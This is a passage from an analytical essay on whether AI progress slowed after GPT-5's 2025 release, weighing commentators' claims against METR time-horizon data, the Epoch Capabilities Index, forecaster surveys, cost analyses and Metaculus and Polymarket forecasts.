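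If he was right, GPT-5 fell short because of a problem shared by dozens of large models from several companies, and making the next model bigger would not solve it. He recommended combining neural networks with explicit symbols and models of the world, an approach known as neurosymbolic AI.

The obvious reply was that GPT-5 had not been a test of scale. Marcus answered that it was surely bigger than GPT-4, and that if OpenAI had chosen not to scale up, it must have known that the returns were shrinking. That is possible, but OpenAI could also have made that choice because chips were scarce and post-training was cheap. Marcus's argument about distribution shift doesn't depend on GPT-5's size, but it is hard to test because companies keep widening the range of problems they train on. A model trained to handle nearly everything people ask for would also be very useful, even if it failed on the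 rest.

Marcus wrote that AI had hit a wall, by which he meant "real progress on some dimensions, but stuck in place on others". He was claiming that AI lacked an ability, but a reader who saw only the word "wall" would think progress had stopped. He also conceded that GPT-5 was "not a terrible model" and might be a moderate improvement.

### From GPT-5 to AI as a whole

Within days, journalists and commentators drew conclusions about the whole field. On 11 August, Michael Rovatsos, an AI researcher at the University of Edinburgh, asked in The Conversation whether AI had "just plateaued". He thought the router might be an admission that language models could not improve enough to deliver AGI. The next day, Al-Sibai collected other outlets' poor reviews in a Futurism article, *OpenAI Has a Major Problem on Its Hands With GPT-5*, and suggested that the industry might be nearing diminishing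 returns.

The Financial Times followed with an article headlined "Is AI hitting a wall?" It quoted Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, who said people had expected GPT-5 to bring "something totally new" and hadn't got it. It also quoted Altman's remark that chatbots were "not going to get much better", although he had added that AI models were still improving rapidly. The newspaper printed a comment by Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's head of policy, that people would naturally focus more on applications than on AGI, but left out his next sentence, which said the technology was still advancing very rapidly. It restored the sentence after he complained.

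On 18 August Bloomberg (2025) ran a column on whether an "AI winter" was coming, meaning a collapse in interest and funding like those of earlier decades. It argued that test scores mean little to customers or chief executives, so companies needed agents that did useful work, or investors might lose patience. This is a reasonable complaint about products, but it doesn't show that the models had stopped improving.

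Cal Newport, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, made the fullest case for this view in the New Yorker that month, and summarised it on his own site in *What if AI Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?* He argued that scaling up pre-training had brought diminishing returns after GPT-4, and that companies had turned to post-training, which improves a model only at particular tasks. In his view, companies could keep reporting higher scores, but the large, general gains were over, at least for a while. He concluded that people could safely stop paying attention to the more extreme predictions.

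His account of the change in methods is broadly right, but his claim that post-training yields only narrow gains is weaker. To support it, he quoted Marcus, who had not heard many companies say that the 2025 models were much more useful to them than the 2024 models. Many people who used reasoning models for their work would have disagreed.

In New Scientist, Alex Wilkins wrote that GPT-5's advance over GPT-4 was smaller on many benchmarks than GPT-4's over GPT-3. He gave two examples when asked, according to Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt*. The first was MMLU, a test of general knowledge, on which GPT-3 scored 44%, GPT-4 scored 86%, and GPT-5 added only a few points. A model at 86% can gain at most 14 points, so GPT-5 could not have repeated the earlier 42-point rise. The second was HumanEval, a coding test, on which scores rose from zero to 67% and then to 93.4%. The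 second rise was smaller in points but removed four-fifths of the remaining failures.

In early September, IEEE Spectrum (2025) quoted a chief executive as saying that AI was sliding into the "trough of disillusionment", the research firm Gartner's name for the slump that follows a burst of excitement. The article also cited an MIT report, according to which 95% of companies' generative-AI deployments had produced "zero return".

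The weakest argument from a product's reception to the state of the technology appeared in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI's ChatGPT-5 Rollout Disaster Ruined My Faith in AGI* (2025), an opinion piece by the consultant Said Kaymakci. He took users' success in getting older models back as evidence of "a plateau in technical development", although many of those users had missed GPT-4o's warmth rather than its abilities.

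### How officials used the disappointment

Kaymakci thought the launch showed the need for more regulation, including a federal board able to pause or recall dangerous AI systems. But two days after the launch, David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, wrote that "the Doomer narratives were wrong" and that predictions of mass job losses were "as overhyped as AGI itself". His White House colleague Sriram Krishnan called the notion of imminent AGI a harmful distraction that was "now effectively proven wrong".

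GPT-5 could not have proved that. Hardly anyone had given 2025 as the most likely date for AGI, and a modest model in August 2025 could make a forecast of 2027 less likely but couldn't refute it. The officials also went further than the critics. Patel considered AI far beyond human level by 2028 "totally plausible". Marcus, in an exchange with Wildeford, suggested that AGI was 8 to 15 years away, and he wrote in *OpenAI's Waterloo?* that it would come eventually, "maybe in the next decade", though not from language models. Any of these dates would give governments reason to prepare for AGI.

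It is less clear that the mood changed policy. Dave Kasten, who works on AI policy in Washington, said "tons of people who barely use AI" were asking him what would happen now that GPT-5 had failed. Obsolete linked Sacks's post to Trump's decision to let Nvidia sell its H20 chips to China. It also cited a think-tank researcher who told the Financial Times that officials now seemed to consider a sudden leap to AGI less likely. But Mowshowitz noted that the administration had made selling American chips abroad a priority months earlier. He thought GPT-5 gave officials a new talking point for decisions they already favoured. He still worried that the government would be unprepared if it wrongly believed AGI was far off.

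### The "reverse DeepSeek moment"

Mowshowitz compared the reaction with the one in January, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1. R1 was good but behind the best American models. People overrated it because they had heard an unrealistically low figure for its cost, enjoyed its app and were seeing a model's reasoning for the first time. He argued that similar circumstances now made people underrate GPT-5. They greatly overestimated the compute it had taken, used it through a faulty router, and often judged the fast model when they should have tried the one that reasons. He agreed that OpenAI had botched the release and overhyped the model.

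The AI policy analyst Dean Ball wrote that the jump in the "performance and utility" of the best models between April 2024 and April 2025, from GPT-4 Turbo to o3, was bigger than the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4. He said people who saw a slowdown in GPT-5 were "fooling themselves". His choice of dates avoids the distraction of the GPT-5 name, and his comparison is a strong answer to anyone who thought progress had ended with GPT-4. But it is a judgement rather than a measurement, and because it stops at o3, it can't show how fast models improved afterwards.

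Another commentator, whom Mowshowitz quotes only as Simeon, suggested how both sides could be partly right. Each jump since GPT-2 might have added less raw ability than the last but more usefulness. Many jobs need a model that almost never fails, so a small gain in reliability can suddenly make a model usable for them. On this view, a critic looking for a major new ability and a programmer whose tools had started to work would give opposite accounts of the same model.

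Brundage made the related point that progress looked slow to people who used only fast, cheap models, quicker to those who used reasoning models, and quicker still to those inside the companies who had access to expensive unreleased ones.

Daniel Eth, another commentator, thought the mood might not last. He wrote that if a rival soon released something better than GPT-5, people could switch from saying that AI was hitting a wall to saying that OpenAI had lost its lead.

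## Whether benchmark results showed a slowdown

Ball's comparison and most of the criticism he was answering relied on judgement. METR and Epoch AI had each measured several years of models on a single scale, so their figures are a better check on whether progress slowed in 2025.

### How METR measured GPT-5

METR takes the length of a task to be the average time of the skilled people who complete it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that these people have about five years of relevant experience on average, but come to each task without knowing the project. Someone who worked on the same software every day would probably be faster. The model attempts each task six times, using tools, and the curve that METR fits to the results has roughly this form:

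P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here P is the model's chance of success, t is the time a person needs, h is the time horizon, and k sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, P is 50% whatever the value of k.

GPT-5's time horizon, the length of task it could complete with a 50% success rate, was 2 hours 17 minutes, compared with 1 hour 32 minutes for o3. At an 80% success rate, GPT-5's horizon was about 25 minutes. A curve through both of GPT-5's figures gives it a 94% chance of completing a five-minute task and a 26% chance of completing an eight-hour one, so its success rate declines gradually as tasks get longer.

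The 50% figure is an average over very different tasks. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Running it again would help only on the tasks with mixed results.

The estimates are also imprecise. METR's 95% interval for GPT-5 ran from about 1 hour to 4.5 hours, and o3's ran from about 45 minutes to 2 hours 45 minutes. The forum user tdko, in *tdko's Shortform*, gave GPT-5's interval at 80% success as 8 to 65 minutes. The overlap between GPT-5 and o3 matters less than it appears to, because much of the uncertainty comes from METR's choice of tasks, and a different set would probably have moved both estimates in the same direction.

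METR's time horizon is not a general measure of a model's quality. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score the results. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had led LMArena in the spring, had a horizon of only 39 minutes.

### Doubling times

Epoch AI used METR's time-horizon figures to compare the jump from GPT-4 to GPT-5 with the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4. GPT-3's horizon was about nine seconds and GPT-4's was a little over five minutes, a 36-fold gain. GPT-5's horizon was 25 times GPT-4's.

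The second gain was smaller, but it also took less time. To allow for that, divide the months between two releases by the number of times the horizon doubled:

doubling time = months elapsed / log₂(gain)

GPT-4 came out about 34 months after GPT-3. A 36-fold gain is 5.17 doublings, or one about every 6.6 months. GPT-5 came out about 29 months after GPT-4, and a 25-fold gain is 4.64 doublings, or one every 6.2 months. By this measure, progress from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was slightly faster than from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

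The comparison with o3 matters more to people who were already using the best models. GPT-5 came out 3.7 months after o3, with a horizon 1.49 times as long. That is 0.57 of a doubling, which implies a doubling time of about 6.5 months. METR's long-run figure was seven months, so GPT-5 was only slightly ahead of the long-run trend.

Some people had reason to expect more. METR's *Progress Report* (2025), covering June to August, noted that capabilities might recently have advanced faster than the long-term trend. METR's original method later gave a doubling time of 109 days for the period since the start of 2024. At that pace, horizons would have grown from o3's level to just over three hours by GPT-5's release. GPT-5's interval includes three hours, so the data can't rule out the faster trend, but its central estimate was below that trend.

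Doubling times calculated over such a short period are unreliable. xAI's Grok 4 had reached a time horizon of 1 hour 50 minutes in July, and starting from it would give a doubling time of about three months. The figures for whole generations are more reliable because a 30% error in one model's horizon hardly changes them.

In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models. It used 228 tasks, up from 170, including 31 that take people at least eight hours, up from 14. The estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% to 3 hours 34 minutes, and the estimate for o3 rose by 29% to 2 hours 1 minute. The estimate for the March 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 5.4 minutes to 3.5. METR did not retest GPT-3, so the first revised figure below combines an old estimate with a new one, as METR did for its own long-run trend.

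| Comparison | Original gain | Original doubling time | Revised gain | Revised doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 to GPT-4 | 36-fold | 6.6 months | 23-fold | 7.5 months |
| GPT-4 to GPT-5 | 25-fold | 6.2 months | 61-fold | 4.9 months |
| o3 to GPT-5 | 1.5-fold | 6.5 months | 1.8-fold | 4.5 months |

The revision further weakens the case for a slowdown. With the new tasks, GPT-5 improved on GPT-4 by more than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3, and in less time. METR's estimate of the doubling time since 2023 also fell from 165 days to 131.

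The new figures also have problems. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 longest tasks and estimated the times for the rest, and GPT-5's new interval ran from about two hours to eight. In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake that had affected its measurements. The doubling time depends a good deal on which tasks METR includes, but neither version of the figures shows GPT-5 falling behind the long-run trend.

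### The Epoch Capabilities Index

METR's evidence comes from one family of tasks. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines about 40 benchmarks, and it has to account for benchmarks becoming too easy as models improve. On MMLU, for example, o3 had already scored 93%. However, a benchmark hard enough to challenge GPT-5 would have been nearly useless for measuring GPT-3.

The index links old and new tests through the models that took both. Its method resembles item response theory, which examiners use to compare students who sat different papers. Epoch AI estimates each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty together, looking for the values that best explain all the scores. A simple version is:

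score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. If a is 1, a model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50%, and one more unit of ability raises its score to 73%. A model three units above the difficulty scores 95%, and one more unit raises its score only to 98%. The same improvement adds 23 points in the first case and 3 in the second, so shrinking gains on an old benchmark are poor evidence of a slowdown.

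Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only the differences between scores are meaningful. Using data from September 2026, Epoch AI fitted a straight line through the reasoning models that set a record when they came out. The last column shows the line's value on each model's release date.

| Model | ECI score | Reasoning-model trend at release |
|---|---|---|
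| GPT-4.5 | 137.6 | 143.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 133.0 | 145.3 |
| o3 | 147.1 | 145.7 |
| GPT-5 | 150.0 | 150.1 |

GPT-4.5 and Maverick were well below the leading models of the time, so people had reason to find them disappointing. GPT-5 was almost exactly on the trend line. It is one of the 13 models that determine the line, but six of the others came out after October 2025. If progress had slowed permanently in August 2025, those later models would have flattened the line, and GPT-5 would probably be above it.

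GPT-4.5 compares better with other models that had no reasoning training. It scored the highest of these models in Epoch AI's data, about two points above their trend line. It was also the last model included in the trend, so its score pulled the line towards it, but the result is still consistent with the view that extra pre-training had continued to help.

o3 was above the trend line and GPT-5 was on it, so the gain between them was a little smaller than usual. GPT-5 gained 2.9 points in 3.7 months, or about 9.5 points a year, compared with 14 for the trend. The margin of error on o3's score is about 1.5 points either way, so the shortfall could easily be noise.

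The index does show a pause after GPT-5. From August until the middle of November 2025, the record rose by only 0.3 points, to GPT-5 pro's 150.3, while the trend line rose by nearly four. The impression in October that nothing much better than GPT-5 had come out was right. But records rise in steps, and o1's score also stood as the record for more than three months after its release in December 2024.

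### A speed-up in 2024

Epoch AI has looked for changes in the pace of progress three times. In its first analysis, which used data up to December 2025, it fitted two connected straight lines to the record scores. In the best fit, the lines met in April 2024, when progress sped up from about 8 points a year to about 15. The 90% intervals were 1.3 to 3.1 times for the speed-up and March 2023 to August 2024 for the date. A similar analysis of METR's horizons found a 40% speed-up in October 2024.

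The bend in April 2024 is hard to attribute to reasoning models, since the first of them came out in September. The method may explain part of the gap, because it required the two lines to meet. A sudden jump in September would therefore have looked like a gradual rise that began earlier.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) allowed for such a jump. It fitted eight possible curves to earlier data and checked how well each predicted later results. It found strong evidence of a speed-up in three of the four measures: the ECI, METR's time horizons and an index of mathematics tests. The best description used separate lines for models with and without reasoning training, with the reasoning line starting higher and rising two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the exact growth rate is uncertain.

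The fourth measure, WeirdML V2, showed no speed-up. It gives models unusual machine-learning problems, with only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggested that this was because companies had not trained models for such restricted conditions. There was also only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which makes a change hard to detect.

If the first explanation is right, the exception supports the sceptics. The other three measures consist largely of programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers. Companies had concentrated their reinforcement learning on these subjects, so progress may have sped up only on the kinds of work they were training for. Epoch AI acknowledged that models might not have improved as quickly on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

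The third analysis, from September 2026, estimated the rates at 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for the others. The three studies use overlapping data, so their results are not independent. Their estimates of when the speed-up began and how large it was differ, but none found that progress slowed in 2025.

### What forecasters had predicted for 2025

A steady trend could still have disappointed people who expected more. Around the start of 2025, the AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, asked 421 people to predict benchmark scores for the end of the year. Epoch AI later worked with the AI Digest and the AI Futures Project to analyse the answers.

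The AI Digest recruited the participants mainly through its newsletter and posts on X, and they were not typical of the public or of AI experts. Most had worked on or studied AI, usually for five years or less. Half expected machines to be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. If 2025 had been a slow year for AI, a group this optimistic should have forecast scores that were much too high.

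| Benchmark | Best score at the start, counting the o3 preview | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software faults) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

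On RE-Bench, the code that the model starts with scores zero and a human expert scores one. The forecasts were almost exactly right on RE-Bench and FrontierMath, too low on Cybench and OSWorld, and too high only on SWE-Bench Verified.

Their written reasons help explain the errors. Some expected companies to avoid publishing high cybersecurity scores, because these might attract scrutiny. They expected rapid gains on SWE-Bench Verified because they correctly believed that companies were working specifically to raise their scores on it. Epoch AI was puzzled that scores weren't closer to 90%, since 87% of the problems had each been solved by at least one model.

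The o3 preview made some forecasts too optimistic, a small, measurable example of the excess enthusiasm of January 2025. The median forecast for FrontierMath went from well below the eventual result before the preview to about 10% too high afterwards. An Epoch AI researcher who had expected the score to clearly exceed 50% also blamed an overreaction to o3.

These results are an imperfect test of GPT-5. Some of the final scores came from models released in November and December, so they might not show a pause in the autumn. Most OSWorld tasks were also changed in July, and the RE-Bench result covered only five of its seven problems. Even so, the year's results roughly matched the median forecast of this optimistic group, so it is hard to say that progress stalled.

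The forecasters' largest error was on revenue. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of the year, but it reached $30.4 billion. Although the survey had given them an outdated starting point, revenue grew about 4.8-fold even from the correct one. But they overestimated public concern. Their median forecast was that 2% of Americans would name computers or technological advancement as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6% did.

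Participants who expected human-level machines by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected them later. People can expect the same scores next year and still disagree about AGI, because they differ on how much the scores mean.

### The case that scores flattered progress

A model can score higher because it thinks better at each step, or because it thinks for longer, which makes every answer more expensive. In *How Well Does RL Scale?*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2025) argued that most of the gains from reinforcement learning had come from longer thinking, and that this should lengthen AGI timelines.

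Ord's *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* separates what reasoning training adds at a fixed answer length from what longer reasoning adds. On MATH Level 5, a set of competition problems, reasoning training raised the score by 34 percentage points. Only 6 of those points appeared when the model was held to its old answer length. The other 28, or 82% of the gain, came with reasoning up to 30 times as long and as expensive. On GPQA, the model gained 9 points at a fixed length, but most of the improvement still came from using more than ten times the compute.

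The division slightly understates the contribution of training, because a model has to learn to use such long reasoning. But it does identify a real limit. In January 2026, Wiblin used Ord's work to argue that companies had raised thinking time from almost nothing to about a minute, and that the world did not have enough chips to raise it to 10 or 100 minutes for ordinary use. If so, much of the improvement would be a one-off.

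Companies could instead spend more on reinforcement learning, which they pay for once. Ord thought this would also be expensive, because he estimated that reinforcement learning might use compute only a millionth as efficiently as pre-training. Pre-training corrects the model after every token, but reinforcement learning, as Newman and Karpathy had pointed out, gives it a single right-or-wrong mark for an attempt that may run to hundreds of pages. Increasing reinforcement learning from almost none to the 2025 level had brought large gains, but another thousandfold increase would take more chips than anyone had.

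Ord's *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* applied the argument to METR's time horizons. METR gives each model a generous budget because it tries to find the best performance the model can reach. Ord used METR's chart of performance against spending to calculate what each model cost per hour of human work it replaced. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks but $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, the same as a human software engineer. o3 cost $350 an hour at its full time horizon. If hourly costs kept rising this way, models would be able to do longer tasks well before companies could afford to use them for that work.

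Ord called this only moderate evidence. The chart covered few models, and METR had estimated the costs of OpenAI's models from the price of o1, which was unusually expensive. He thought the true costs might be several times lower.

Another objection is that high scores may not carry over to work that is hard to check. Wiblin wrote that reasoning models became much better at mathematics and coding in 2025, but could not suddenly book a flight or organise an event. A senior employee at an AI company told him this had lengthened the employee's timeline, because one plausible route to very rapid progress had been for skills learned on checkable tasks to transfer broadly to other work.

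METR had found a similar gap within software. In a randomised trial, experienced developers working on their own open-source projects took 19% longer when they could use AI tools from early 2025, although they believed the tools had made them faster. METR also gave an AI agent a small set of tasks from the trial, and its code often passed all the automatic tests but very rarely passed human review. These tools were older than GPT-5, but a time horizon can't reveal this kind of failure, because METR's tasks are graded by the same sort of automatic test.

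Models also showed weaknesses in simulated jobs. In Vending-Bench 2, a model starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending-machine business. Wiblin reported in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* that models in mid-2025 typically finished with about $1,000, while the test's creators thought a good human player could make more than $60,000. The best strategy involves unusually hard bargaining with suppliers, so a poor result may be a poor guide to how well a model would run a real shop.

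Finally, companies choose what to improve. Anthropic often put SWE-Bench Verified first when it announced a model, and some people's jobs were to raise scores on that test. Fixing software bugs is useful, so this doesn't make the gains false. But if companies mostly work on the abilities that benchmarks measure, the average benchmark score will rise faster than an average of everything people want from AI.

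### Replies about cost

The argument about cost weakened in 2026. *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, points out that a model uses more compute on a bigger task, just as a person takes more time. It reserves the term "inference scaling" for gains that come from spending more relative to what a person would cost.

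Redwood then analysed METR's data on that basis. For each model, it took successful attempts at tasks close to the model's 50% horizon and divided the AI's cost by the human cost. The ratio stayed at around 3% as models improved. For GPT-5, the median successful attempt at a task of one to two hours cost $1.29, far below Ord's estimate of $120 an hour.

The two calculations measure different things. Ord found the budget at which a model's horizon stopped growing, then divided that budget by the length of the horizon. But some successes on much longer tasks also raise the horizon, so the budget has to cover those tasks too. Ord therefore divided the cost of a roughly four-hour task by a horizon of less than two hours.

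Redwood also tested the effect of capping AI spending at 1/32 of the cost of paying a human to do the same task. Even with that cap, the time horizon had doubled about every three months since 2024, nearly as fast as with no cap. This is the most direct evidence against the concern that METR's trend depended on very high spending.

Counting only successes makes AI look cheaper, because models may succeed mostly on cheap tasks and companies also pay for failures. Redwood found that including failures made little difference for most models but noticeably raised the costs of o1 and o3. The analysis used METR's tasks, so it doesn't measure what AI costs on less orderly work.

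Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* answered Ord differently, arguing that the price of reaching any given level of ability falls quickly. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the price per token at equal performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) partly shared Ord's concern, warning that benchmarks can misrepresent what a given amount of money buys, but they also found that the price of a given score had fallen remarkably fast. Wiblin gave the example of the original ARC-AGI test, on which OpenAI spent about $4,500 a question to set a record score in late 2024 and about $11 a question to match it a year later.

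Epoch AI also noted that there was little public data on how reinforcement learning scales, and that companies had probably made it more efficient since o1 and o3. Ord's estimate of a millionfold penalty may therefore be right about the information in each attempt but a poor guide to what the next model will cost.

In July 2026, Wiblin partly withdrew his earlier suggestion that longer thinking accounted for more than half of the gains in 2025 and was making AI uneconomical. After Redwood's analysis, he no longer expected the cost to hold AI back much in the next few years, though he noted that this was one analysis of one benchmark.

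His retraction was about cost. Models were still writing far longer chains of reasoning, and Ord's division of the gains on MATH and GPQA still stands. Redwood's work also did not address the weak transfer to messy tasks. Wiblin thought models had improved at those tasks too, but he knew of no test that could show whether the gap with their performance on cleaner tasks was closing. The weak transfer seems to be the part of the case against benchmarks that has held up best.

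### Why an on-trend model felt flat

Wiblin described GPT-5 as "bang on the existing capabilities trend" and a massive flop in the public imagination. Both can be true because a trend covers years, while people compare a new model with the last one they used.

Nine models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o1 and o3, set new records on the Epoch Capabilities Index between GPT-4 and GPT-5. GPT-5 scored 23.8 points higher than GPT-4, but only 2.5 points higher than o3-pro, the previous record holder. Someone who had switched to each new model as it came out already had about nine-tenths of the improvement before GPT-5 was released. GPT-5 would have seemed a much larger advance if OpenAI had released nothing between it and GPT-4.

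Many everyday requests also had little room for improvement. Fitting METR's curve to each model's 50% and 80% time horizons gives both o3 and GPT-5 a 97% chance of success on a task that takes a person two minutes. On a four-hour task, the chances are about 30% for o3 and 39% for GPT-5. These are rough estimates for software tasks, but they show how a horizon can grow by half without helping someone who asks short questions. Even someone who gave both models four-hour tasks would need to try quite a few before the difference became obvious.

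Expectations account for the rest of the disappointment. By METR's original estimates, GPT-5 achieved most of the improvement over GPT-4 that people expected from its name, but that improvement had arrived gradually over 29 months. Altman's comparison of GPT-5 to a PhD-level expert encouraged people to look for all of it on the day of the August release.

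## How forecasting platforms and prediction markets moved

Two kinds of website published running figures for people's expectations about AI, and they produced those figures in different ways.

Forecasting platforms such as Metaculus combine forecasts from volunteers. For a question about when something will happen, each person spreads their probability over the possible dates, and Metaculus publishes a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. A scoring system rewards accuracy and encourages people to update their forecasts, as The Decoder explains, but nobody wins or loses money when an AGI question resolves.

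On a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if a stated event happens. A contract that pays $1 and trades at 14 cents implies a chance of roughly 14%. Someone who believes the real chance is 30% can expect to profit by buying, which pushes the price up. Polymarket and Kalshi use real money, and Manifold uses a play currency. Metaculus medians are closer to the results of an opinion survey that scores its respondents on accuracy, though Wiblin calls Metaculus a prediction market, as people often do.

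### What the two Metaculus questions require

Wiblin's figures come from the Metaculus question *When will the first general AI system be devised* (Barnett, 2020). A play-money version of it, Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, reproduces an earlier wording of the rules. One AI system has to meet four conditions:

- It passes a two-hour Turing test, a conversation in which judges try to tell the machine from a person. The judges ask difficult questions meant to expose it, and the participants can send text, images and audio.
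- It assembles a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 racing car, or something equivalent, from instructions written for people. It can use whatever robotic hardware it needs.
- It averages at least 90% on MMLU, the test of general knowledge, and scores at least 75% in every subject.
- It solves at least 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a set of programming exercises, with a single answer to each.

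A single system must have all four abilities, so four specialised programs joined together would not count. The system should be able to explain its reasoning on the knowledge test, for example, or name the car's parts as it builds. The question resolves as soon as a system demonstrates all four abilities, its developers credibly state that it has them, or a majority of a three-person committee (the question's author and two AI experts) decides that it has them.

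Metaculus' strong AGI question is partly about robots because it requires assembling a model car, and GPT-4.5, Llama 4 and GPT-5 had little bearing on robotics. The question might stay open for years after an AI could do every desk job. A system could also meet all four of the question's conditions without being able to learn on the job, which Patel considers essential. A Manifold market, *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, stood at 76% yes, but only seven people had traded.

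A second question, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020), involves no robot. It requires one system to do the following:

- pass an easier Turing test, of the kind used for the Loebner Prize, a chatbot competition
- score 90% on Winograd schemas, sentences in which common sense determines what a pronoun refers to
- match the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American university entrance exam
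- learn the old Atari game Montezuma's Revenge well enough to explore all 24 rooms, with less than 100 hours of play

According to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026), Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, counted three of these four criteria as met by February 2026. He credited the Turing test to GPT-4.5, the Winograd schemas to GPT-3 and the SAT to GPT-4, which left only the Atari game, Montezuma's Revenge. The rules require a single model to meet all four, though a newer model could presumably meet the three that Mollick credited to different models. Companies have little commercial reason to train a general model on Montezuma's Revenge, so this median may partly reflect how long it will take for someone to try.

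### Two years later, or three and a half

The table gives the available values, with their dates, for both questions. The "middle half" runs from the date by which forecasters gave a 25% chance of arrival to the date by which they gave a 75% chance.

| When Metaculus showed it | General AI: median | General AI: middle half | Weakly general AI: median |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 1 Jan 2032 | Jul 2027 to Apr 2043 | – |
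| Start of 2025 | Jul 2031 | – | – |
| February 2025 | 4 Apr 2030 | Oct 2026 to Apr 2038 | – |
| End of June 2025 | – | – | 7 Feb 2027 |
| Mid-July 2025 | – | – | 2 May 2027 |
| About 11 October 2025 | Oct 2033 | – | 15 Aug 2027 |
| End of October 2025 | Jun 2033 | Oct 2028 to Jun 2045 | 17 Oct 2027 |
| January 2026 | Nov 2033 | – | – |
| March 2026 | Sep 2032 | – | – |
| June 2026 | Feb 2033 | Mar 2029 to Jun 2041 | 23 Jun 2028 |
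| Between July and October 2026 | 8 Nov 2030 | Mar 2028 to Oct 2036 | 3 Sep 2027 |

Wiblin found that the median forecast date for general AI was 28 months later in late January 2026 than at the start of 2025. He thought this shift was a fair reflection of the mood in the AI industry and "not cataclysmic".

Wiblin's two dates miss an earlier move in the opposite direction. The Metaculus median was January 2032 in December 2024, and by February it had come forward 21 months, to April 2030. *Forecasting AGI* (Ånestrand, 2025) also puts the median at mid-2030 on 4 February. People were then excited about o3, and GPT-4.5 was about to come out. By mid-October the median was three and a half years later than its February low, a larger swing than Wiblin's figures suggest.

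How much of this change happened at each release is unknown. The February value is from shortly before GPT-4.5, but no dated value for the general question is available near 5 April, when Llama 4 came out, or 7 August, when GPT-5 did. The median could have moved within a single week or gradually over eight months.

The weakly general question on Metaculus has values closer to GPT-5's launch, and they look more like drift. Its median was 7 February 2027 at the end of June and had moved 12 weeks later by mid-July, three weeks before the launch. It moved another 15 weeks later over the next three months, which included the launch, and nine more weeks before the end of October. The median therefore moved faster just before and just after those three months than during them.

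Some of this movement comes only from the passage of time. If a forecaster thinks that AGI, if it hasn't arrived yet, has the same chance of arriving in any given year, their expected wait stays the same and their median moves a year later with every year that passes. The median for weakly general AI was about 22 months away in both mid-July and mid-October. Any effect of GPT-5's release in August was therefore either too small to see or had disappeared by mid-October.

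The same adjustment roughly halves Wiblin's figure of 28 months. The forecast wait for general AI was six and a half years at the start of 2025 and about seven years and nine months in late January 2026, an increase of 15 months. The other 13 months are the time that passed between the two forecasts.

By mid-March 2026 the general median had moved earlier, to September 2032, but in June it was back at February 2033. It then moved more than two years earlier, to 8 November 2030, which is the latest available value on Metaculus and dates from some time between July and October. That is eight months earlier than the median at the start of 2025, but seven months later than the median in February 2025.

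Forecasts on the two questions did not always move together. Between the end of October 2025 and June 2026, the median date for general AI moved four months earlier, while the median for weakly general AI moved eight months later. It would be odd for people to expect the harder achievement sooner and the easier one later, but the unfinished Atari game may explain the difference.

Metaculus's forecasters had not expected GPT-5 to be AGI, though Marcus wrote after its launch that "loads of people" seemed to have sincerely expected it to be. In February the forecasters gave a general AI system only a 25% chance of arriving by October 2026, more than a year after GPT-5 came out. Another Metaculus question, on whether OpenAI would claim within 30 days of GPT-5's release that it was AGI, resolved "No".

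### Launch day on Polymarket

The sharpest market move was in a Polymarket contract on which company would have the best AI model at the end of August. Marcus reported that OpenAI's price fell from 75% to 14% within an hour on the day GPT-5 launched, and he took this as a sign of how far the company's credibility had dropped. In the forum discussion *Google's Genie is more impressive than GPT5*, one reader noted that Google's price had risen from about 25% to about 80%.

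The contract defined "best" narrowly, according to the rules reproduced in Struct's *Will Google have the top AI model on August 31*. It would pay out on the company with the highest LMArena score at noon, New York time, on 31 August. If two companies tied, the one whose name came first alphabetically would win. The rules used the ranking with "style control" off, meaning without LMArena's adjustment for the length and formatting of answers.

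This detail decided the outcome, because GPT-5 debuted in first place only with the adjustment. Without it, Gemini 2.5 Pro led by 1471 points to 1462. Under LMArena's formula, a nine-point lead means Gemini would be expected to win just 51.3% of votes between the two. But the contract paid out only on the leader, so this small gap was enough to move OpenAI's price by 61 points.

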